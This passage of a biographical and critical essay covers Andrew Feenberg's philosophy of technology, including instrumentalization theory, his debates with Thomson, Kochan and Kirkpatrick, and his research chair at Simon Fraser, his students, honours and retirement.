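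The example shows that people can mistake a habit for a necessity, but not that there are no necessities. Parliament also removed children from the mills over several decades, which gave employers time to adjust. Feenberg's claim that such reforms involve no real trade-off is too strong. Thick boiler walls cost money in 1852, and they still do. If nobody lists the expense separately any more, that is because people have stopped arguing about it. His better reply is that engineers look for designs that satisfy several demands at once, such as the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. He admits that new demands can reduce efficiency until someone finds such a design, and says only that someone "usually" does.

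Another objection is that Soviet factories ended up looking like American ones, which is surprising if technology leaves so much open to choice. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg replies that the Soviets never developed an industrial technology of their own. They imported Western machines and management methods, which had been shaped by the needs of capitalist owners, and the hierarchy came with them. He traces that hierarchy to what he calls operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to the people affected. Managers with this freedom tend to choose designs that preserve it. The explanation is plausible, but determinists can reply that no large industrial country has yet built the alternative.

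### Instrumentalization theory

Boilers and assembly lines show that values are built into particular designs. Feenberg developed instrumentalization theory to explain in general how this happens. The theory has two levels, which he originally named primary and secondary instrumentalization.

At the primary level, people take something out of its surroundings (decontextualization) and strip it down to its useful properties (reduction). For example, loggers cut down a tree and remove its branches and bark. At the secondary level, people fit the result into a network of other things and practices, and give it a social meaning. The wood counts as lumber only if it has the width and thickness that builders need and building regulations specify.

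Feenberg means the two levels as aspects of one process, which an observer can separate only in analysis. The loggers choose which tree to cut because they already know what builders want, so both levels are present from the first cut. Readers may naturally take the levels as a sequence in which engineers first make a neutral object and society then adds its values, and Feenberg blames himself for this confusion. "Primary" and "secondary" sound like first and second, and in his early work he also wrote that capitalism eliminated the secondary level. He now says that capitalism removed many traditional meanings and substituted new ones. He tried unsuccessfully to correct the misreading in *Transforming Technology*, and in *Technosystem* he renamed the levels "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization."

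The primary level draws a good deal on Heidegger, who thought that modern technology makes everything appear as a resource to store and use. Feenberg accepts this description but rejects the fatalism he finds in it. He complains that Heidegger wrote so abstractly that he couldn't tell electricity from atom bombs. A theory that can't make such distinctions can't help anyone choose between two power stations. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger even said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers.

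The philosopher Iain Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, objected that Feenberg had misread Heidegger. Heidegger used the "essence" of technology to mean the way things make sense to people in a particular age, which can change, and not a permanent nature that all machines share. He also did not recommend passivity, but wanted people to use devices while remaining able to let them go. Thomson's example is the Amish, some of whom leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt family life. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it strengthens their community.

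Feenberg wrote two replies. In *Constructivism and technology critique* (Feenberg, 2000), he maintained that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work, however his followers interpret it. In *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* (Feenberg, 2000), he called Thomson "persuasive on several points" but not on the main one. Thomson had conceded that Heidegger judged particular technologies badly, but separated those judgments from Heidegger's deeper account of how things make sense. Feenberg answered that the bad judgments follow from the deeper account.

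Thomson seems right about what Heidegger meant by essence. But the example of the Amish supports Feenberg more than Heidegger, because the Amish examine particular devices and decide together which to allow. Thomson admits that pacemakers and hearing aids are a problem for the rule that people should be able to give up a device. A reviewer of Thomson's later book, *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, accepted that Heidegger was not a simple ahistorical thinker, but conceded that Heidegger's thought may not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes.

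### What users know

So far the argument shows that people could choose different designs, but not that the public should help choose them. For that Feenberg needs a third premise, that the people who live with a technology know things its designers do not. He likes to cite Plato's remark that the user of a tool knows it better than the maker, though he treats the two kinds of knowledge as complementary. In a 2019 interview, *On Technology, Capitalism, Art and Imagination* (Schmidt-Gleim, Pérez López and Feenberg), he compared life among technical systems to a "reality test" for the knowledge behind them, since experts make mistakes like everyone else and ordinary people experience the results.

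He uses the case of Flint, Michigan, where lead contaminated the water supply, to explain how the two kinds of knowledge meet. Residents noticed the colour and the smell, and a scientist helping them tested the water and identified the lead. In chemical terms, the scientist understood lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Words such as "health" and "safety" belong to both vocabularies, so people can use them to turn a complaint into something an engineer can act on. The engineer then translates it into a specification, which results in a new technical code.

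Feenberg calls a success of this kind, such as the arrival of messaging on Minitel, a "democratic rationalization" because it serves interests the original design ignored. He chose the name to challenge Max Weber, who used "rationalization" for the spread of calculation and control and thought it led to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. On Weber's view, people who resist can only be irrational, but the protesters Feenberg describes want better engineering.

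Kochan questions whether Feenberg has a sound idea of what counts as knowledge. Their dispute concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. The night before, Roger Boisjoly, a specialist at the company that built the boosters, had warned against launching but couldn't support this with adequate figures. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch concluded that the engineers and managers had applied their usual standards and found no clear reason to stop. Collins and Pinch were following the principle of symmetry, which requires a researcher to explain the winning and losing sides of a controversy in the same way. Feenberg suspected that the managers had demanded numbers mainly to stay on schedule, and he worried that a symmetrical account leaves no one to blame. Kochan replied that nobody at the meeting, including Boisjoly,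 treated a personal impression as evidence. He thought Feenberg was appealing to private knowledge and to an ideal reason that stands outside society.

Feenberg answered that Boisjoly's observations were less scientific than a rigorous study but just as social, and that symmetry tends to hide the role of power. The first point is fair, since engineers learn through their profession what to look for in a damaged seal. On the second, Kochan's argument is stronger, because Feenberg admitted that he had not studied the accident independently, and a general suspicion of managers is not evidence about the managers involved.

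Feenberg later adapted the principle. He told McCarthy that researchers studying a conflict should treat the official plan for a system and the rival plans of the people inside it as equals. For example, a factory owner and a union leader each have a plan for the factory, and researchers shouldn't dismiss the union leader's merely because the law backs the owner's. This approach doesn't determine which plan is better, but it keeps researchers from assuming the answer.

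### When the public is wrong

Experience can mislead people as well as correct experts. Feenberg's example is the movement against vaccination, which he regards as simply mistaken. He concedes that "democratic publics have also been known to make bad decisions" and that people without technical training are easy to fool.

Feenberg's most interesting reply is that the public's failures are easier to see than its successes. City residents once demanded cleaner air, and the car industry resisted until legislation forced it to change. Automotive engineers now learn pollution control from their textbooks, so the public no longer has reason to protest, and people forget that it was right. Opponents of vaccines can't get their ideas into medicine, so they keep protesting. Anyone who judges the public by current protests will therefore think it more foolish than it is.

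This is a good point about memory, but it also applies to bad demands, since a mistake that the public succeeds in imposing becomes normal practice too. In Historical Materialism, Feenberg cited Germany's turn from nuclear power to renewable energy as a sign of what movements can achieve. Germany also burned more coal than it would have with its reactors running. The public and the experts may both be wrong about whether that was a good trade-off.

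Feenberg argues that experience of dictatorship and democracy gives people reason to prefer democracy in politics, and he extends this preference to technical systems, though he does not claim that democracy guarantees good technology. His concern goes beyond fair procedure, because who controls a system affects what engineers build. He says scientists and journalists have craft skills, as plumbers do. His everyday rule of thumb is that people should generally trust those who have mastered a craft and whose colleagues have checked the work, but be careful when someone stands to make money from the answer.

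He is less helpful about who decides when the two sides still disagree. He told McCarthy he was not convinced that public interventions should have formal institutions, such as citizen juries, because technical work is too specialised and takes too long. He expects people to act through protests, lawsuits and boycotts, nearly always after a technology is in use. That approach worked for boilers, though it took thirty-six years. It suits technologies whose damage is visible and whose design can still be changed, but it offers much less protection against irreversible damage.

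### Critical constructivism

Feenberg now calls his theory critical constructivism. He takes the claim that social groups choose among designs from constructivism, the approach of Pinch and Bijker, and the criticism of a society that treats efficiency as the only standard from the Frankfurt School. Graeme Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, admires the result but warns that a theory with so many sources risks eclecticism, the forcing together of ideas that don't fit. He asks, for instance, how Feenberg can use Michel Foucault's attack on the human sciences and still defend progress through technical reason.

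*Critical Constructivism* lists Kirkpatrick's book among the commentaries on Feenberg's work, but Feenberg gives a general defence instead of answering critics one by one. He cheerfully calls his combination of sources "eclectic" and argues that each makes up for a weakness in another. Constructivists can show that a company and a community fought over a design, but they have trouble explaining why companies so often win. Marx can explain this by competition, which obliges owners to control workers and cut costs whatever their personal motives. Feenberg keeps the criticism of a purely instrumental attitude found in Heidegger and the Frankfurt School, but drops the idea that technology as such is to blame.

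The defence works if capitalism is a structure that determines how much power people have. Bruno Latour, one of the most influential figures in STS, would not accept that premise. He thought power was something to explain, by tracing how people gather allies, and could not itself explain anything else. Feenberg says he can't argue for the existence of structure in the article and appeals to most of social science since Adam Smith. So Kirkpatrick's worry remains, though it depends more on this disagreement than on the number of sources.

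Tyler Veak objected from the left that local struggles over technology leave the world market unchanged. Feenberg (2000) replied that the left had paid too little attention to technology, although technical issues were becoming central to many kinds of protest. That is a reason to study such struggles, but it doesn't show that they combine into anything larger. Feenberg had hoped in *Questioning Technology* that patients, environmentalists and hackers might eventually join forces, but Thomson pointed out that egalitarian groups are notoriously bad at holding large alliances together. Feenberg has since argued in *Historical Materialism* that any future socialist society would inherit today's technical systems, so improving them is worthwhile in any case. He told McCarthy in 2023 that socialism itself was "not a live option today."

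## Simon Fraser University, collaborators and recognition

In 2003, the year he turned sixty, Feenberg left San Diego State for Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver, where he became Canada Research Chair in Philosophy of Technology. The post was in the School of Communication, though he had spent thirty-four years in a philosophy department.

### The chair

A Canada Research Chair is a professorship that the federal government funds and a university fills. The number of chairs each university gets depends on how much its researchers receive from the three federal granting agencies. Individuals cannot apply. According to the Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair*, the university nominates someone, and at least three experts in the field review the proposal. Tier 1 chairs, for researchers whose peers regard them as world leaders, bring the university $200,000 a year for seven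 years. Tier 2 chairs, for researchers at an earlier stage, bring $100,000 a year for five. The program had announced the same sums and terms in 2001, shortly before Feenberg's appointment.

Feenberg's CV and university biographies give his title without the tier, but it was almost certainly Tier 1, because Tier 2 was for emerging researchers and he was already well established. The dates also support Tier 1, since two Tier 2 terms would have ended in 2013 and his Simon Fraser University homepage still gave the title in March 2019. Even two Tier 1 terms would have ended in 2017. The program now allows only one renewal, but the 2001 rules applied that limit only to Tier 2, so Feenberg may have had a third term, or he may just have left the title on his homepage after his term ended.

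Feenberg's earlier work may explain why a communication school wanted a philosopher. From 1999 the National Science Foundation funded two of his projects on computer networks, one on the ethics of virtual communities and the other on the values that go into the design and use of networks. He was developing TextWeaver, his discussion software, and in 2001 he had joined the advisory board of the journal *New Media & Society*. He had also taught outside philosophy, in departments of French, media studies and applied economics. A university has to show that a chair suits its research plans, and by 2003 Feenberg had been studying online discussion for two decades.

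### The lab and its studies

At Simon Fraser, Feenberg directed the Applied Communication and Technology Laboratory, where he and his graduate students studied how people use digital networks. He lists several grants from these years, including two for projects that ran from 2004 to 2007. "From Panopticon to Synopticon" examined how people cope with surveillance. A panopticon is a prison in which a few guards watch many inmates, while in a synopticon many people watch a few. "Learning Spaces" examined how people experience simulated and mediated environments.

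Some of this research went into *(Re)Inventing the Internet* (2012), which Feenberg edited with Norm Friesen, an educational technology researcher. The book's case studies cover computer games, online education, surveillance and civic life. They treat the internet as an unfinished technology whose users still help decide what it is for.

"Rationalizing Play," which Feenberg wrote with Sara Grimes, then a doctoral student, and first published in 2009, applies his theory to games. Children who invent a game can change its rules whenever somebody objects, but the software for an online game with millions of players has to define every permitted action beforehand and measure the results, much as a market prices goods or a bureaucracy sorts applications. Grimes and Feenberg concluded that a large game is a rational system in its own right, although nobody plays it to be efficient. The company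 that runs the game also controls its rules, so players who want something different are in the position of Feenberg's workers and patients. The comparison is useful but limited, because a player who dislikes the rules can stop playing, while a patient with ALS has nowhere else to go.

Feenberg was not always the main author of the lab's work. Simon Fraser University credits Catherine Hart as principal author of a 2014 article on American cybersecurity policy, and Feenberg's colleague Dal Yong Jin as that of a 2015 article on how social networks make money from what their users post.

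### Co-editors and co-authors

The first book Feenberg edited was *Marcuse: Critical Theory and the Promise of Utopia*, with the philosophers Robert Pippin and Charles Webel. His list of books dates it to 1987, but his list of articles and a Simon Fraser University biography date it to 1988. His chapter, "The Bias of Technology," discussed what became a main theme of his later books. In 2007 he and William Leiss edited an anthology, *The Essential Marcuse*. Leiss had also written his doctorate under Marcuse at San Diego and was known for a book on the idea of dominating nature.

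Alastair Hannay, a philosopher at the University of Oslo and a translator of Kierkegaard, edited the journal *Inquiry*. Feenberg published "Subversive Rationalization" there in 1992 and two more articles on technology by 1996. He was a visiting scholar in Oslo in the early summer of 1994, and the following year he and Hannay published the collection *Technology and the Politics of Knowledge*.

Feenberg edited *Modernity and Technology* (2003) with the historian Thomas Misa and the philosopher Philip Brey to bring theorists of modern society together with researchers in STS. He told McCarthy that in the early 1980s, Wiebe Bijker and others who opposed nuclear weapons and pollution took what Bijker called an "academic detour." They developed a method of case studies that universities would accept, which, in Feenberg's account, made STS a successful discipline. Feenberg thinks they still meant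 to undermine technocracy, even when their work looked apolitical. He adds that environmental problems have since made it necessary to study economic interests again.

Feenberg worked on online communities with Maria Bakardjieva, a communication scholar. Their article "Involving the Virtual Subject" concerned the ethics of research on these communities. Members leave a written record that a researcher can copy without asking, and ethicists usually saw this as a threat to privacy. But many groups are open to anyone, so their members can hardly expect secrecy. Bakardjieva, the principal author, and Feenberg argued that the deeper problem is alienation, because people write to one another for their own purposes and researchers use their words for something else. They concluded that members should have some influence over the research. Feenberg had said much the same about patients in drug trials,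 who also wanted more than protection.

A second essay by the two, "The Online Community Debate: Citizens or Consumers?", opens *Community in the Digital Age* (2004), which Feenberg edited with the political theorist Darin Barney. The essay contrasts the internet as a market with the internet as a meeting place. Social media soon made it harder to treat these as alternatives. A support group on Facebook is a real community, and the company also earns money by showing its members advertisements. Jin and Feenberg examined this combination in their 2015 article, "Commodity and Community in Social Networking," which starts from Marx.

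Feenberg's main collaborator on Japan was the philosopher Yoko Arisaka. In "Experiential Ontology" (1990), they traced Nishida's philosophy to his early idea of pure experience, which is experience not yet divided into a mind and the things it observes. Nishida had found a version of this idea in the American philosopher William James, and Arisaka and Feenberg also wrote an essay in Japanese about Nishida and James.

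This work led Feenberg to ask whether Western science is true everywhere or is only one culture's way of seeing. He answered McCarthy with a story from the eighteenth century. Genpaku Sugita, a Japanese doctor, noticed that a Dutch anatomy book showed the organs in different places from the Chinese texts he had trained on. Some of his friends thought Western bodies were different, and others thought the Dutch could not draw. Sugita took both books to the dissection of an executed prisoner and saw that the Dutch one was more accurate. He and his friends published it in Japan in 1774. Yet many people in Japan still use Chinese medicine, for reasons unrelated to anatomy. Feenberg takes the story to mean that people from different cultures can settle a factual question together without one culture replacing the other. The story supports him on anatomy, which anyone could check by looking, but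 it helps less with whether a treatment works, which is harder to find out.

### Students

Feenberg's best-documented student is Darryl Cressman, a Canadian who now teaches at Maastricht University. Cressman read the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Harold Innis as an undergraduate and compared critical theory with Bruno Latour's actor-network theory for his master's degree. He then did his doctorate with Feenberg. In Penttilä and Cressman's *Critique, technology, and innovation* (2025), an interview recorded in 2024, he describes the doctorate as years of "reading and discussing a lot of philosophy of technology."

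Cressman recommends Feenberg's books as both intellectual history and political argument, because they lead readers back to Lukács, Heidegger and Marcuse, and to less familiar figures such as Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of machines. He criticizes the many philosophers of technology who date the useful part of their subject from its turn to empirical case studies in the 1990s. He thinks this is bad history and gives them an excuse to avoid questions of power.

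Cressman also values Feenberg's use of Marcuse's idea of potentiality. A bud on a tree already contains what it will become, although an observer sees only a bud. Cressman says that Feenberg treats technology in the same way, with possible uses belonging to the device rather than being added to a neutral object by ethicists afterwards. One of his examples is the audio cassette, which its designers did not intend for copying music to share with friends, though that use now seems obvious. The comparison is imperfect, because a bud can become only a leaf, a shoot or a flower, while a device has many possible uses, and people tend to call one of them inherent only after somebody has discovered it.

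Cressman differs from his teacher, Feenberg, on which cases to study. Feenberg looks for moments when users changed a technology, as with Minitel. Cressman would now like more research on what stops them, such as designs, habits and organisations that have become hard to change over decades. This is a fair request, because Feenberg's idea of operational autonomy explains in general why users lose, but most of his detailed cases are successes, and readers can't tell from those alone how often users lose.

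Feenberg told McCarthy about a talk that Latour gave to hundreds of young people in a Vancouver cinema around 2017. Latour said that nobody can separate facts from values, which makes controversies such as climate change hard to decide. The students wanted to know how to decide them anyway, and one asked whether "political economy" might help. Latour supposed that it might. On the way out, Feenberg told him that the term was "a Canadian codeword for Marxism." The student had meant that one could check whether the people in a dispute had a financial reason to lie.

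### Honors and books about his work

Feenberg received most of his recognition from other philosophers after *Questioning Technology*. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis included him among the six thinkers in *American Philosophy of Technology* (2001), alongside Albert Borgmann, Hubert Dreyfus, Donna Haraway, Don Ihde and Langdon Winner. Achterhuis also wrote the chapter on Feenberg, "Farewell to Dystopia." In the autumn of 2001, Feenberg was the Hixon-Riggs Professor at Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college in California. In the spring of 2002, he was the Austin J. Fagothey, S.J. Professor in the philosophy department at Santa Clara University.

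From 2013 to 2019, Feenberg was a program director at the Collège International de Philosophie in Paris. Derrida, whose lectures he had attended in 1967–68, helped found it. Simon Fraser University's profile, *Andrew Feenberg*, gives the dates as "2013–1019," an obvious misprint.

Three collections of essays discuss Feenberg's work. Tyler Veak, who had criticised Feenberg from the left, edited *Democratizing Technology* in 2006. Darrell Arnold and Andreas Michel edited *Critical Theory and the Thought of Andrew Feenberg* in 2017, and Feenberg contributed a chapter to it. In 2022 Cressman edited *The Necessity of Critique*, a commemorative volume that reprints Feenberg's general defence of critical constructivism. Cressman told Penttilä that the range of contributors surprised him. They included philosophers, people in industrial design and media theory, and two Hegelian Marxists from the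 Czech Republic who wrote about Czech thought in the 1960s.

Journals have published symposia on Feenberg since 1997, including a special issue of *Social Epistemology* in 2008 and a special section of *Thesis Eleven* in 2017. *Questioning Technology* has appeared in French, Italian, Japanese and Norwegian, and other books of his in Chinese. His work has attracted particular interest in Brazil, where he taught at the University of Brasília, a philosophy journal published a colloquium on him in 2015, and two collections of his essays came out in Portuguese, in 2010 and 2022.

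### Retirement

Feenberg has retired, although some sources still describe him as holding the chair. Below the Radar introduced him as a professor in its first episode of 2021. The abstract of his interview with McCarthy, which the journal accepted in March 2023, refers to the posts he held "before his retirement."

Feenberg probably retired in the second half of 2021. The news menu of Simon Fraser University's School of Communication, which generally lists the newest stories first, has an undated headline announcing his retirement. The headline is just above a tribute to the composer R. Murray Schafer, who died in August 2021, and a little below a story about fighting fires that the university files under autumn 2021.

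The confusion comes from the university's profile, which calls him "Professor Emeritus, Canada Research Chair" and says in the present tense that he directs the lab. Only the emeritus title is current. Under Simon Fraser University's *Eligibility for Emeritus Status*, a professor with ten years' service receives that title on retiring and keeps it for life. A research chair ends, and the Canada Research Chairs Program no longer lists Feenberg as a chairholder. The Wikipedia article *Andrew Feenberg* still said in 2026 that he holds the chair.

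He did not stop writing. *The Ruthless Critique of Everything Existing* and at least two new articles on technology appeared in 2023.

### Artificial intelligence

In his 2015 conversation with Jandrić, Feenberg said that the field of artificial intelligence was built around "fictional promises that will never be fulfilled." As a forecast of what the software could do, this has turned out badly, since by 2026 language models could write fluent prose on almost any subject. A language model generated the online book "Andrew Feenberg — On AI," so the book doesn't show whether he has changed his mind. His argument against determinism never depended on the forecast, and Cressman has applied that argument to AI. Cressman told Penttilä in 2024 that his students were certain that AI would affect them and that they could not affect it. He considers the second belief a form of determinism, and it would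 be one no matter how capable the software became.
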